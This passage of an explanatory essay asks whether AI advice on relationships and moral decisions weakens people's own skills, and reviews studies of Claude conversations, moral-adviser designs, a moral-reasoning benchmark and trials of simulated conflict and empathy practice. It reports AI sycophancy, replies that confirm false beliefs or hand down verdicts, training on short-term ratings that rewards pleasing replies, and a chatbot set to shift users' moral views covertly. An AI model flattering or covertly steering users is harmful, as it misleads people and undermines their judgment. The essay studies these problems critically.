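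The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training methods reward disempowering replies. Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply, such as one that confirmed a false belief, passed a moral verdict or told the user what to do. They then generated 32 replies to each and used a preference model to select the one with the highest score. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. Training with such a model would therefore do little to encourage or prevent disempowering replies.

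One of the test conversations resembles the brother's situation. A user has drafted a message to a roommate who keeps paying the utility bills late, but worries that sending it will make things awkward. One reply told the user to send it. Another made much the same case for speaking up, then asked what the user was afraid the roommate would say. The preference model scored the direct reply higher (1.03 against 0.63), and the researchers' grading model classified only the direct reply as disempowering. Many good friends would also have said "send it", so some of what the researchers count as a risk is ordinary, decisive advice.

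### The rise during 2025

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. It rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to these models, because the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping when the models came out.

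A shift in topics explains at most part of the rise. People rated more conversations about personal matters as the year went on, but the rise also occurred within those topics. Users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people may have had less reason to rate conversations about code, so a larger share of the rated conversations were about their lives. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, so the figures can't establish that users in general were handing over more decisions.

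Claude has also changed since then. About 62% of the December conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has replaced. In a study of conversations from March and April 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of those in which people sought guidance on relationships. Anthropic then trained its next model, Opus 4.7, partly on examples of such guidance, which halved the rate compared with Opus 4.6. Less sycophancy should mean fewer one-sided verdicts, but it would have less effect on scripts, because a user can ask even a candid assistant to write all his messages.

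### Outcomes and capacities

Sharma and colleagues say their concept concerns outcomes, not capacities. In their example, someone who wants to protect a local forest but has little time has an AI write a comment to the authorities. If the comment misstates her position, she has acted against her values, even though she could have written a good one herself. Conversely, the brother might send a letter that expresses exactly what he means, but have an assistant write it because he no longer can. His conversation might look harmless on their scales.

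The researchers also argue that deskilling isn't always disempowering. People who can no longer navigate by the stars lose little if they have GPS. They say losing a skill is disempowering when people need it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values. Noticing that a sister is hurt and judging what one owes her fit that description far better than navigating by the stars does. Moral deskilling would therefore count as disempowering by their definition, but they did not try to measure it.

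The data could not have shown whether users lost skill. The study looked at each conversation separately and did not connect those from the same person, so a man asking Claude to write his first apology looks the same as a man asking for his fiftieth. It also did not test what users could do without Claude. The model that rated actions was instructed not to consider whether users should be developing their own skills. A student who has Claude write a whole science paper therefore gets a rating of "none", while one who has it write an ethics paper gets "mild", although both have missed the practice.

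Some of the summaries nevertheless read like evidence of deskilling. The one about dating messages describes users who kept returning "without developing independent communication capacity". A model inferred this from conversations in which people had help, which can't show how they write without it. In another group, users said things like "I can't think for myself anymore". They could have lost some of that ability, but someone exhausted by a divorce, or someone who had always found decisions hard, could say the same thing.

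Chat records could provide better evidence if researchers followed the same users over time. Some people paste in their own draft and ask what they have missed, and that draft is a sample of their unaided work. If a user's first drafts improved over a year, that would suggest the user was learning. If the drafts became shorter and vaguer, the user might be losing the skill, or might just be putting in less effort because Claude would fix them. Researchers would need users' permission, and they would learn nothing about people who never write a draft.

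### People who said they had learned

Interviewers can at least ask the same person about the time before and after they started using AI. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, 21 of them Chinese, between June and August 2025. All had asked AI how to handle conversations with other people. Wan and Hwang use the term "AI-guided communication" for cases where the user asks for an analysis or a strategy and then speaks or writes in their own words.

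In close relationships, these users mostly preferred not to send AI-written messages, which they found machine-like. Many said they turned to AI only when they had run out of ideas. That fits the earlier suggestion that people mainly delegate the quarrels they don't know how to handle.

About half thought AI had done little or nothing for their relationships, yet most of them planned to keep using it, for example to calm down or get through a difficult conversation. The other half thought it had helped, and tended to use it less over time. Some said they had learned enough to manage alone, while others had cut back because they feared becoming dependent.

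One participant, whom the researchers call Jimmy, used to miss hints from women he was dating and kept asking AI what to do next. He now has a girlfriend and says he can handle similar situations on his own. Another, Maggie, noticed that the AI's replies usually began with empathy, then explained why the feeling made sense, and then offered suggestions. She started doing something similar, acknowledging the other person's good intentions before giving her own view. If these accounts are accurate, the AI worked as scaffolding, although nobody had designed it to withdraw its help and the users did that themselves.

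Several participants said that AI had taught them to see the other person's side. Richard, who is blind, was heartbroken when his parents wouldn't let him attend his grandfather's funeral, and assumed that they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they were afraid for him in the crowd and worried that grief would overwhelm him. He became more willing to talk to them and felt closer to his family. Yet what other people think or feel was also the most common subject of potential false beliefs in the Claude conversations. Whether such a suggestion helps or misleads depends partly on how confidently the assistant makes it and partly on whether the user checks it. Another participant, Coco, came close to checking. She had felt that her parents blamed her after she lost her money in a scam, and once the AI suggested that they were worried about her, she explained her feelings to them.

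The findings from the interviews and the chat records may conflict less than they seem to, because the two methods sample different people. Someone who learns from Claude and stops asking adds no more conversations to the records, while someone who returns every evening adds one each time. A random sample of conversations therefore overrepresents people who keep asking. Interviews can be skewed the other way. Wan and Hwang recruited through social media posts and personal contacts, and people who can't write a text message without help may be less keen to spend an hour discussing it with a stranger.

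Self-reports are also weak evidence of skill. The researchers asked participants whether they felt more capable of handling similar situations alone, but people can feel more capable without being so. The researchers didn't test how participants handled a new quarrel without help, or compare them with people of the same age who had never used AI this way. Participants' use might also have fallen for other reasons, such as Jimmy needing less advice on finding a girlfriend because he now has one.

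Some people who felt they had improved weren't sure the skill was their own. Coco said AI made her sound like a good communicator, and she wondered whether she would still be one if she stopped using it.

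## Moral assistants designed to question the user rather than decide

The people who told Wan and Hwang that they had learned from AI were using assistants not designed to teach them. Philosophers were planning assistants for that purpose years before chatbots could hold the conversations it requires. They call these assistants artificial moral advisers, and they disagree about how much of the thinking the software should do.

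### One decision and three advisers

Suppose that some years after the dinner, the brother's mother is 84, widowed and living alone. She has fallen twice since Christmas. She wants to stay in her house, and she once made him promise never to put her in a home. His sister lives nearby, visits every day and is worn out. He lives two hours away, and he asks an assistant whether their mother should move into care.

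Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, would have the brother state his principles first. They begin by observing that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup, for example, may not know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin end up. Software could collect such facts, apply the user's principles to them and recommend the option that fits best. If the brother couldn't state any principles, the software could ask what he would do in various cases and work out rules from his answers. It could also consider other people's values, so his mother's and sister's might count too.

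The "ideal observer" in the title comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who imagined a judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion and is always consistent. Firth's judge gives verdicts that apply to everyone, but this adviser's conclusions apply only to its user. Its advice that the brother ought to move his mother means that he ought to if these are his principles.

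In 2020, Lara and Deckers proposed a different assistant that starts with no list of values. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) describes how it would mostly ask the user questions, such as why they hold a view and whether that is their final reason. It would also check the user's facts, point out vague words, contradictions and biases, and suggest ways to carry out a decision once the user had made it.

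Landes, who also led the later experiments on the laptop promised to an uncle, favours this Socratic design, as do his co-authors. They add a criterion for judging any design. If it is raining, Rahij can tell Sonja so, or he can point out of the window. She learns the same fact either way, but her knowledge depends on his word only if he tells her. They call software that works like telling an authority machine, and software that works like pointing an inspiration machine. The difference lies in how the user treats the output, so a user can take a question such as "Are you sure you want the steak?" as a verdict, or a flat assertion as something to argue with.

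The table gives an invented reply of each kind to the brother's question.

| Adviser | Possible reply | What he still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Applies his principles | "You ranked her safety above her independence. Of the places you can afford, the home on Mill Road fits best. Live-in help comes second." | Choose the principles, accept or reject the advice, tell his mother |
| Asks for reasons and consistency | "You said she should decide for herself whether to go on driving. Why is this different? What do you mean by 'safe'?" | Judge what he owes her, explain why, tell his mother |
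| Offers a claim to argue with | "Some would say the promise no longer binds you, because neither of you foresaw the falls. Would your mother accept that?" | Test the claim, imagine her view, judge what he owes her, tell his mother |

Even by asking questions, the Socratic assistant does some of his thinking for him. It points out an inconsistency he might have missed, since he might never have connected his mother's driving with her house. A hint in mathematics can similarly contain half the solution. He still has to face his mother himself, whichever of the three assistants he uses.

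The first adviser is most useful when the brother lacks facts, such as which homes have enough staff at night. Howell saw little harm in deferring to others about facts. But the brother could know all the facts about the homes and still not know whether to break his promise.

Landes and colleagues ask what happens if the adviser stops working. They argue that a user who received only recommendations would be back where he started, because he never grasped the reasons for them. This thought experiment, a version of the unaided test, gives good reason to expect no improvement. But deskilling would mean ending up below the starting point, and the adviser could cause that only if it also displaced practice the user would otherwise have had.

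The philosopher Iskra Fileva offers an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's skill. A community finds its moral mistakes because many people check what they are told, even when it comes from priests, parents or philosophers. Fileva thinks everyone therefore has a duty to use their own moral judgment, and that people who always defer are free-riding on those who don't.

### Hearing his own principles back

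Suppose the brother tells the first adviser that nobody has to give up their own life for a relative. The adviser recommends the home, and he feels that something impartial has agreed with him. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, warn that such an adviser could become an echo chamber for the user's moral views. Landes and colleagues point out that people tend to think their own values are better than other people's. They may therefore trust a machine built on those values too readily, and feel their moral work is done once they have set it up.

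Giubilini and Savulescu reply that users will sometimes find the advice hard to accept, which should make them think again. A utilitarian might hear that she ought to give most of her income to charity. She could decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. If the brother had put safety first, the adviser might recommend moving his mother next week against her will. If he recoiled, he would learn that he doesn't really rank her safety above her freedom.

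This reply works well when the advice is unwelcome. But an echo does the most harm when the advice is what the user hoped for, and then nothing in the design prompts him to reconsider. Giubilini and Savulescu also want a panel of moral experts to set basic limits, so that the adviser never recommends killing or stealing, for example. Those limits would still allow the advice that a son who wants his weekends back hopes to hear. Stricter limits would rule out more, but, as Galatolo and colleagues note, deciding where to set them means taking a moral position.

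Volkman and Gabriels (2023) describe a dilemma for AI moral advisers in *AI Moral Enhancement*. An adviser that only helps people follow the values they already have can't improve them much. If its designers build in better values, users who don't share those values must either obey the machine or carry on as before. The second claim seems too strong, because the adviser might instead change their minds by giving reasons. The philosopher Michał Klincewicz has proposed an assistant that tries to persuade people in this way, but somebody has to decide what it should persuade them of.

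A later proposal, iSAGE, would train a language model on one person's past decisions and moral views. It might echo that person's views even more closely, but it could also challenge them. For example, it might remind the brother that when his father was ill, he argued fiercely for keeping him at home. Landes and colleagues count it as an inspiration machine for this reason, provided that it prompts him to reflect and doesn't just predict his choice.

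### Questions that steer

The Socratic assistant avoids echoing the user by challenging whatever they say. In a later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that the assistant's neutrality and rigour would strengthen people's ability to make their own moral decisions. He compares it with a human teacher who uses the same method, looking at teaching skill, neutrality and capacity to motivate.

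It is hard to keep questions neutral, though, because somebody has to choose them. If a user is deciding whether to move their mother into care, "What if she falls at night and can't reach the phone?" and "What would she lose if she left the house?" are both fair questions. An assistant that usually asked the first and seldom the second would probably lead more users to choose care, even if it never recommended it.

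The Hong Kong experiment gives some reason to worry that questions can steer users. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues instructed to shift people's moral ratings relied largely on questions and ended every reply with an open one. The neutral chatbot also ended its replies with an open question, so that ending doesn't show whether a chatbot is steering the user. The experiment can't show how much the questions contributed, because the persuasive chatbot also put forward considerations. It also differs from a Socratic assistant, which nobody would instruct to persuade in secret. But designers could tilt the assistant's choice of questions without meaning to, and the brother would find that harder to spot than a bad recommendation.

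Lowering an adviser's standing might not stop it from strongly influencing people's decisions. Landes and colleagues think an inspiration machine needs enough standing for people to take its questions seriously, but not so much that they obey it. In their example, Sonja laughs when a joking colleague asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, but checks her work when a statistician asks. In the laptop experiments, however, people's judgments moved about as far after advice from a chatbot that had just proved useless as after advice from a helpful one. This result may not hold generally.

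Volkman and Gabriels would give up on neutrality. They observe that the historical Socrates had a point of view and was not "a neutral librarian". They propose several "AI mentors", each trained in one tradition, such as Stoicism or Buddhism, that would argue with the user and with one another. A Confucian mentor might begin with what a son owes his mother, and a Stoic one with which parts of the situation he can control. Each mentor would have a bias, but he would know the bias from the mentor's label, and the other mentors would argue against it.

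Having several mentors with competing views deals with hidden steering better than a single neutral questioner could, but it also lets the brother stop as soon as he reaches a mentor who excuses him. Volkman and Gabriels admit that competing views may make moral improvement harder, and they think making things harder is a philosopher's proper job.

Any assistant that asks users for reasons raises a different worry. Volkman and Gabriels describe experiments in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who had sex once, by mutual consent and with contraception. Most participants condemned it but struggled to explain why, and many kept their judgment even after their explanations failed. Volkman and Gabriels conclude that people understand little of their own morality and would benefit from learning to articulate and defend it. But the man deciding about his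 mother may have a sound feeling that he can't defend, and an assistant that kept asking why could talk him out of it. A more articulate man could use the same questions to practice his excuses.

Better arguments also needn't lead to better conduct. Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in motives, including a greater willingness to give something up for other people. Yet the questions they recommend mostly test a user's reasoning. They expect better motives to follow but haven't measured whether they do. The brother might still not visit every weekend, even if he finishes the conversation with a clear and consistent view that he should.

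### When someone needs an answer

Suppose the mother has fallen a third time, the hospital wants to discharge her on Friday, and her son has slept only four hours. If he asks what to do and the assistant replies, "What do you mean by 'safe'?", he may reasonably close the app. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that moral thinking is draining and that being confronted with one's own inconsistencies can be infuriating. They treat this as a problem of motivation, but for someone in distress, the questions may come at the wrong time.

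Giubilini and Savulescu make a suggestion that fits his state better, which is to connect the adviser to sensors that detect when a user's body is likely to distort his judgment. They cite a study that linked low blood glucose to aggression between spouses, and suggest that a warning might lead someone to postpone an argument. The hospital won't wait until he has slept, but he might be able to postpone part of the decision. An assistant could tell him to ask about a temporary place for his mother, which would cover the next few weeks without settling where she will live. It could then leave its questions until the following weekend.

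Some people need a plain answer, even if it weakens their own moral skills. A woman who asks whether it is normal for her husband to take her phone and threaten her shouldn't have to define "normal" first. Questions make most sense when the user has time, a mistake wouldn't be dangerous, and the user will have to make the same kind of judgment again. An assistant would have to recognise those conditions from a few typed lines, and would sometimes misjudge them.

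### A test for language models

All these designs assume that software can reason competently about morality. Galatolo and colleagues built a test of this ability called AMAeval (AMA stands for "artificial moral assistant"). They objected that most earlier tests scored only a model's verdict, which the model might reach for bad reasons or by matching patterns in its training data.

They divide moral reasoning into steps. Given a dilemma, the assistant lists the possible actions and their likely consequences. It then works out what an abstract value, such as loyalty, requires in that situation and checks each action against that requirement. For the brother, loyalty might require that he not leave his mother among strangers. Moving her into a distant home would then fail the check, while moving her into one near his sister might pass.

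The test covers the last two steps, deriving a requirement and applying it. OpenAI's GPT-4o models wrote the dilemmas and the chains of reasoning, including plausible bad ones, and human judges from a pool of eight rated them. The tested models had to rate existing chains as the judges had and write their own, which a separate trained model marked. The table shows the best result any model achieved on each part.

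| Step | Rating existing reasoning | Writing its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| From a value to a requirement | 42% matched the human rating | 80% approved |
| From a requirement to a judgment on an action | 71% matched the human rating | 98% approved |

Overall scores combined these parts, with a penalty for ratings far from the human ones. Qwen 2.5-32B scored highest, with 62.19 out of 100, followed by Gemma 3-12B with 61.94. The lowest score was 24.53. Larger models generally did better, although in the Gemma, Phi and Qwen families the largest model scored below the second largest.

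The writing scores are less impressive than they look, because the model that graded them agreed with the human judges only 75% of the time on each step. The models had to choose among five labels, so 42% is not as poor a result as it seems. The clearest result is that models were better at applying a requirement than at working out how a value applies in a particular case. The second task is closer to practical wisdom, and it is the one the brother most needs help with.

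Galatolo and colleagues tested only openly available models and excluded those trained to reason at length before answering. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what a good assistant could do now.

A high score would also not show whether the software improves the user's moral reasoning, because the test examines only the software. A model can get full marks by doing all the moral reasoning itself, but it gets no credit for asking a question that leads the user to do it. Galatolo and colleagues think people improve when they encounter sound and convincing moral reasoning. They may be right, but someone who reads only the model's recommendations could use it for years without encountering its reasoning.

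### Effects on the user

*Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special form of intelligence than to become more intelligent oneself. A questioning assistant is meant to help users become more intelligent, and only testing them without it can show whether it does.

No published trial appears to have shown that a questioning assistant improves people's moral judgment after they stop using it. The proposals described above are arguments and designs, and Volkman and Gabriels say that whether their mentors would be good enough to help students is "an empirical matter". They would judge success as a philosophy teacher does, by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity of what the user contributes to a discussion. A teacher could assess that with the mentors switched off, but a user could do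 well in the discussion and still neglect the people close to them.

In the closest experiment, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups discussed moral questions with a supportive AI teammate, a contrarian one or none. The researchers scored how well speakers backed up their claims with reasons or qualifications, which is not a direct measure of deskilling. Scores averaged 0.86 with the supportive AI, 0.77 with the contrarian one and 0.76 without AI. Only the supportive AI's effect was statistically significant, and it could be tiny, since the interval around the estimate runs from 0.01 to 0.18.

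This slightly weakens the case that people reason better when a machine opposes them, although opposing people is not the same as patiently questioning them. The scores also describe discussions in which the AI took part, so they can't show whether anyone reasoned better later.

Evidence from the board game Go is more encouraging. Landes and colleagues mention a study in which professional players improved after observing how AI programs play. So people can learn from a program's moves even if it wasn't designed to teach. But Go players find out who won, while the brother may never find out whether he was right to move his mother. In Bastani and her co-authors' mathematics trial, students who had practised with an assistant designed as a tutor later did about as well without it as classmates who had practised without AI, but no better.

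### What companies tell their assistants to do

Companies have adopted part of the philosophers' idea. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think the decision through by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons, rather than give an answer. In its Model Spec, the general rulebook for its models, OpenAI also tells them not to flatter users.

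By contrast, the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

OpenAI's rule depends on what the user asks. It would cover the brother's question about his mother, but it may not cover a request to write an apology, because he would already have decided to send one. Anthropic's rule depends on what the user would want if he thought about it. It could apply to the apology too, since he might want to be able to write one himself later in life. But Claude would have to guess this, because most people who ask it to write an apology don't mention their long-term hopes.

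Neither text shows how the assistants behave. Anthropic found sycophancy in conversations about relationships that took place after it published the constitution, which suggests that Claude does not fully follow it. But that finding concerns flattery and is little evidence of whether Claude encouraged people to think for themselves.

Outsiders could check OpenAI's rule fairly easily by putting a few hundred such questions to the ChatGPT app and counting the verdicts. They would also have to read the replies that contain no verdict, because "Only you can decide that" may end a person's thinking as quickly as "leave him" does.

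### Ratings today and skills next year

Companies also train assistants in ways that may work against these rules. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, point out that developers tune models largely on short-term signals, such as users' ratings and choices between two replies. These signals show whether a reply pleased someone at the time. Denton and colleagues call the neglect of later effects "alignment myopia".

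Such a system puts questions at a disadvantage, because answering one takes effort now and may not help the user until the next difficult decision. In the study of Claude conversations, the preference model scored a plain "send it" higher than a reply that asked a question, but across all the test conversations it did little to favour or discourage disempowering replies.

The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. It is more persuasive about what the ratings miss than about what users lose. It lists "atrophy of interpersonal skills" among the long-term risks, but its only source for this is an article whose title calls for research on *potential* harms.

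Measuring success over a longer period can also mislead. Denton and colleagues describe how companies that use recommender systems to choose what people see on social media found that clicks and likes were poor guides to users' interests. Many switched to measuring long-term retention, which can reward addictive products. Retention would be an especially bad measure for an assistant that teaches. Some of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed used AI less because they had learned to manage alone, and a company measuring retention would count them as failures.

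A better measure would track what users can do over months or years. Diaries and repeated surveys can do this, but they are hard to run on a large scale. Users' lives also change in many other ways, so it is hard to trace a result to one habit of the assistant. The results usually arrive after the company has finished training the model. Denton and colleagues add that training on written principles reduces dependence on ratings but still generally judges one reply at a time. A well-written apology would get the same mark whether it was the user's first or fiftieth.

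Assistants that question the user may also be paternalistic. The brother asked where his mother should live, and he may resent an assistant that has decided he needs practice. Even if practice would be good for him, his exhausted sister might prefer a quick decision, and his mother has more at stake than either of them. Landes and colleagues concede that such an assistant goes against the common expectation that these products should make life easier.

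Some people prefer a chatbot that doesn't flatter them, but they may want its honest opinion without wanting to think the decision through themselves. A company could let users choose in advance, while calm, to be questioned, so that they don't take the easy way out later. But they could still turn the questions off when they most wanted an answer.

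## Simulated conversations for practising conflict and empathy

An assistant that asks good questions might help the brother decide what he owes his sister, but he would still have to tell her. Mediators and doctors often practise hard conversations with an actor or a colleague, which costs money and takes time to arrange. A chatbot can play the same part whenever someone wants to practise. Researchers have also tested this use of AI more fairly than most, because several teams trained people with a simulation and then watched them handle a new conversation without help.

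### How Rehearsal works

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that lets people practise a quarrel by text against a simulated opponent. The program uses a theory of negotiation in which people in a dispute can discuss what each side wants and why (interests), appeal to a rule or a standard of fairness (rights), or make threats (power). A tenant kept awake by her flatmate's music could explain that she starts work at five and ask what would suit them both, point out that the lease forbids noise after ten, or threaten to call the landlord. Threats and appeals to rules tend to provoke more of the same, so under the theory, people should rely on interests where they can. The program expands this list to eight strategies, adding cooperative ones such as proposals and concessions, and neutral ones such as stating facts.

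The user picks one of 12 scenarios or writes their own, and the opponent opens with an angry message. Each round then goes like this:

1. The user names the strategy behind the opponent's message. After two wrong attempts, the program offers multiple choice.
2. The user writes a reply, and the program labels its strategy.
3. The program shows alternative replies that use other strategies, and scores how likely each is to make the quarrel worse.
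4. The user can press a fast-forward button to see how the opponent would probably answer any of these, then sends either their own reply or one of the alternatives.
5. The program chooses the opponent's next strategy, and only then writes the opponent's words.

The program includes the scoring and the last step because GPT-4 made a poor opponent without them, offering solutions early on even when the user had offered none. A version that tracked only how heated the quarrel was kept giving angry replies whatever the user did. Two of the researchers ranked replies without knowing which version had produced them, and found those from the full program the most believable.

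### A quarrel without the program

The researchers recruited 40 Americans online. All got a four-minute video about the strategies and a written summary, and half also practised with Rehearsal on three scenarios. Everyone then argued by text in an unfamiliar scenario, without Rehearsal or the notes, against a researcher who did not know who had practised.

Over ten messages, participants who had practised appealed to interests 3.0 times on average, compared with 1.5 times in the control group. They made 2.9 proposals, compared with 1.5, and used threats or other forms of power 1.0 times, compared with 2.9. All these differences were statistically significant. They did not score significantly higher on a quiz about naming the strategies, so practice seems to have improved their use of the strategies more than their ability to name them.

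Participants took this test without AI help, in a new quarrel with a human opponent. Most studies of AI advice don't include such a test. But the control group did not practise at all, so the experiment can't show whether practising with an AI is better than practising with a friend who plays the opponent. The opponent in the test was a researcher who followed the theory, retaliating against threats and giving way to repeated cooperation. Participants therefore used their new strategies on someone who responded as the theory predicts, and nobody measured whether a real opponent would have felt better treated.

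The strategies are also a better guide to calming people down than to acting well. Suppose the sister practised with Rehearsal before confronting her brother. "I told you that in confidence" may be the most important thing she has to tell him, but the program would probably label it a rights strategy, because it appeals to a norm, and suggest something softer.

Practice can improve people's skill without making them want to use it. Two people who had practised did fairly well on the quiz but made only one appeal to interests in the final quarrel. One explained that they were stubborn and hadn't wanted a rude person to get their way.

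### Practice with and without feedback

Rehearsal combines a simulated opponent with feedback, so its results don't show which of the two helped. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared practice with and without feedback. They recruited 94 novice counsellors in the United States and Britain, who each had text conversations with three simulated patients. The first conversation was a ten-minute baseline. During the second, a 20-minute practice session, half the novices could open AI comments on each message they had sent, with a suggested rewording if the message fell short. The third was a ten-minute test in which nobody received comments.

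The table shows how the share of messages with each feature changed between the first conversation and the last, in percentage points.

| Feature | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 |
| Strong reflection of what the patient said | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
| Unsuitable suggestions (fewer is better) | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

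The only statistically significant difference between the groups was in empathy. Louie and colleagues also report that the feedback group improved at reflections and questions. These results are less certain, because neither gain appears to remain significant after the correction for multiple tests they describe.

Some of the fall in empathy among people who practised without feedback may be due to the last patient. Everyone met the same three patients in the same order, and the last one was less open about her feelings, which prompted factual questions instead. Both groups faced her, so the 15-point gap between them is still good evidence that feedback made a difference.

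The size of that gap is less certain, because the model that gave the feedback and the software that scored the messages were trained on the same collection of annotated transcripts. The feedback group may partly have learned a style that scores well.

The group that practised alone also became more confident in its listening skills, while its empathy scores fell. If the same happened to the brother, he could finish twenty practice apologies more confident but no better at apologising.

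### Trials from 2026

The largest trial is *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026). Diyi Yang of Stanford worked on this study and the two above, so they are not entirely independent. In three short text conversations, 968 Americans tried to comfort an AI partner playing someone who had, for instance, lost a job or a parent. Between conversations, some got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human expert, some got both, and the rest got neither.

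An AI model scored how well participants showed empathy. The AI coach raised scores by about one standard deviation, and the videos raised them by about half as much. About 22% of participants who had only the coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those who practised without feedback. The average effect was large, but most people who had the coach did not clearly improve. The same model, GPT-4o, also did the coaching, but 150 human judges mostly agreed with it when two conversations had clearly different scores.

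After their conversations, 87% of people thought they had shown considerable understanding, but by the AI model's assessment only 9% had done so effectively. How empathetic people considered themselves in general did not predict how well they did. The brother, for example, could feel terrible about his sister's tears and still tell her that she just needs to move on.

This training is for comforting people about troubles that somebody else caused. The coach discourages people from turning the conversation to themselves, which is sensible when a colleague has lost her job. But to apologise, the brother has to talk about himself enough to say what he did.

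Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, used a test closer to an in-person conversation. They randomly assigned 51 clinicians and students to spend 30 minutes either reading about how to talk to seriously ill patients or practising with SOPHIE, a speaking avatar of a woman with incurable lung cancer. SOPHIE also gave feedback. Before and after the session, each participant had a video call with a human actor playing a patient. The actor rated them, as did four people who watched the recordings without knowing who had practised or which call came first.

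On a scale from 0 to 1, the SOPHIE group's overall score rose by 0.15 and the readers' by 0.06, a significant difference. But the SOPHIE group started lower, at 0.52 compared with 0.59, and finished only slightly higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.65. Part of its larger gain may be due to chance, so the true benefit is probably smaller than the difference in gains.

The longest trial found no clear benefit. Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, gave 22 of 50 British medical students a text-based simulated patient for three months, on top of the usual course, and asked them to do at least ten 20-minute sessions. In the students' ordinary practical exam, the AI group improved by about four points more than the others, but the confidence interval ran from 14 points worse to 22 points better. The trial was too small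 to rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

Practice with people may still be better. Wang and colleagues cite a trial by Tyrrell and others in which 378 students practised with an AI patient or a human actor. The students' ratings of their own skills improved with both, but more with the actors. But Wang and colleagues also cite a trial of 56 students in which exam scores were higher after practice with an AI patient than after conventional role play.

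### Repetition, feedback and fading help

Repetition alone did little in the two trials that tested it, though both lasted less than two hours. A simulated partner can still teach without a coach if its reactions depend on what the user does. The simulated patients in the counsellor study had instructions to resist advice, and both groups ended up giving less unsuitable advice. But the patients reacted the same way whether or not the user showed empathy. Louie and colleagues think this is one reason people without feedback began to show less of it.

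Feedback seems to work best when it is specific. Counsellors who saw more good examples of empathy in the suggested rewordings showed more empathy in the last conversation, even after accounting for how much they showed at the start. There was no such link for reflections or questions. Feedback can also discourage people. After the AI corrected six of seven messages from one participant, that participant felt that nothing they wrote would ever be right for it.

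The timing of help may also matter. The counsellors had to send a message before they could see a better one, but Rehearsal shows alternatives while the user is still choosing, so someone could click through a whole quarrel using the program's words. Rehearsal's users did not end up worse off, unlike the students who used an ordinary chatbot in Bastani's mathematics trial. However, Rehearsal's control group had not practised, so a version that held back the alternatives until the user had replied might work even better.

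In these experiments, the help stopped when the test began instead of fading as people improved, and some counsellors felt less secure without it. A fading version of Rehearsal could show alternatives in every round of the first quarrel, only on request in the second, and only afterwards in the third. Researchers could compare it with the present version by testing everyone a month later. None of the experiments described here had a long gap before the test, so they show that people can learn from a simulation but not how long the learning lasts.

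### What a simulated sister leaves out

Simulations give people little practice at noticing that something is wrong, because the problem is obvious from the start. The simulated opponent in Rehearsal starts out angry, and Kumar's AI partners began by describing their troubles, whereas the brother's sister only went quiet at dinner.

The simulation also lacks the siblings' relationship. The brother could write his own scenario for Rehearsal, but it would contain only his side of the story, and GPT-4 would generate the rest. Shaikh and colleagues did not rigorously evaluate user-written scenarios. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI partners differed from human ones in spontaneity and in how they adapted to the context.

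Real people also hide their reactions. One of Louie's counsellors complained that the AI patient kept politely refusing advice, whereas most people would eventually say the advice was a good idea just to make the counsellor stop. The sister might say "it's fine" for the same reason, and practising with someone who always shows displeasure wouldn't prepare her brother for that response.

Mistakes in a simulation have no real consequences, and Rehearsal even has a button that restarts the conversation. This is partly an advantage. One person who practised with SOPHIE tried new approaches because no real patient could be hurt. But Vallor's doubt about simulators applies here too, because a man who stays calm when he can start again may not stay calm in a real conversation with his sister.

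The sister may also refuse to make up with her brother. Rehearsal's simulated opponent becomes cooperative after enough cooperative messages, and Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes good faith on both sides. Some people won't change their position, and some conflicts are too dangerous to resolve this way. The sister might accept every word of the apology and still not want to see her brother for a year. If he had learned from the program that the right words end a quarrel, he might think she was being unfair. Designers could make some simulated opponents refuse, but he could still close the window and forget about them.

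Another approach is to help people during real quarrels. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) describes a system that gives couples suggestions while they argue by text. Couples used it in their own conflicts for four weeks. The relationship and the consequences are real, but the assistant helps them, so these quarrels don't test how well couples handle conflict on their own.

### Mediators that draft the agreement

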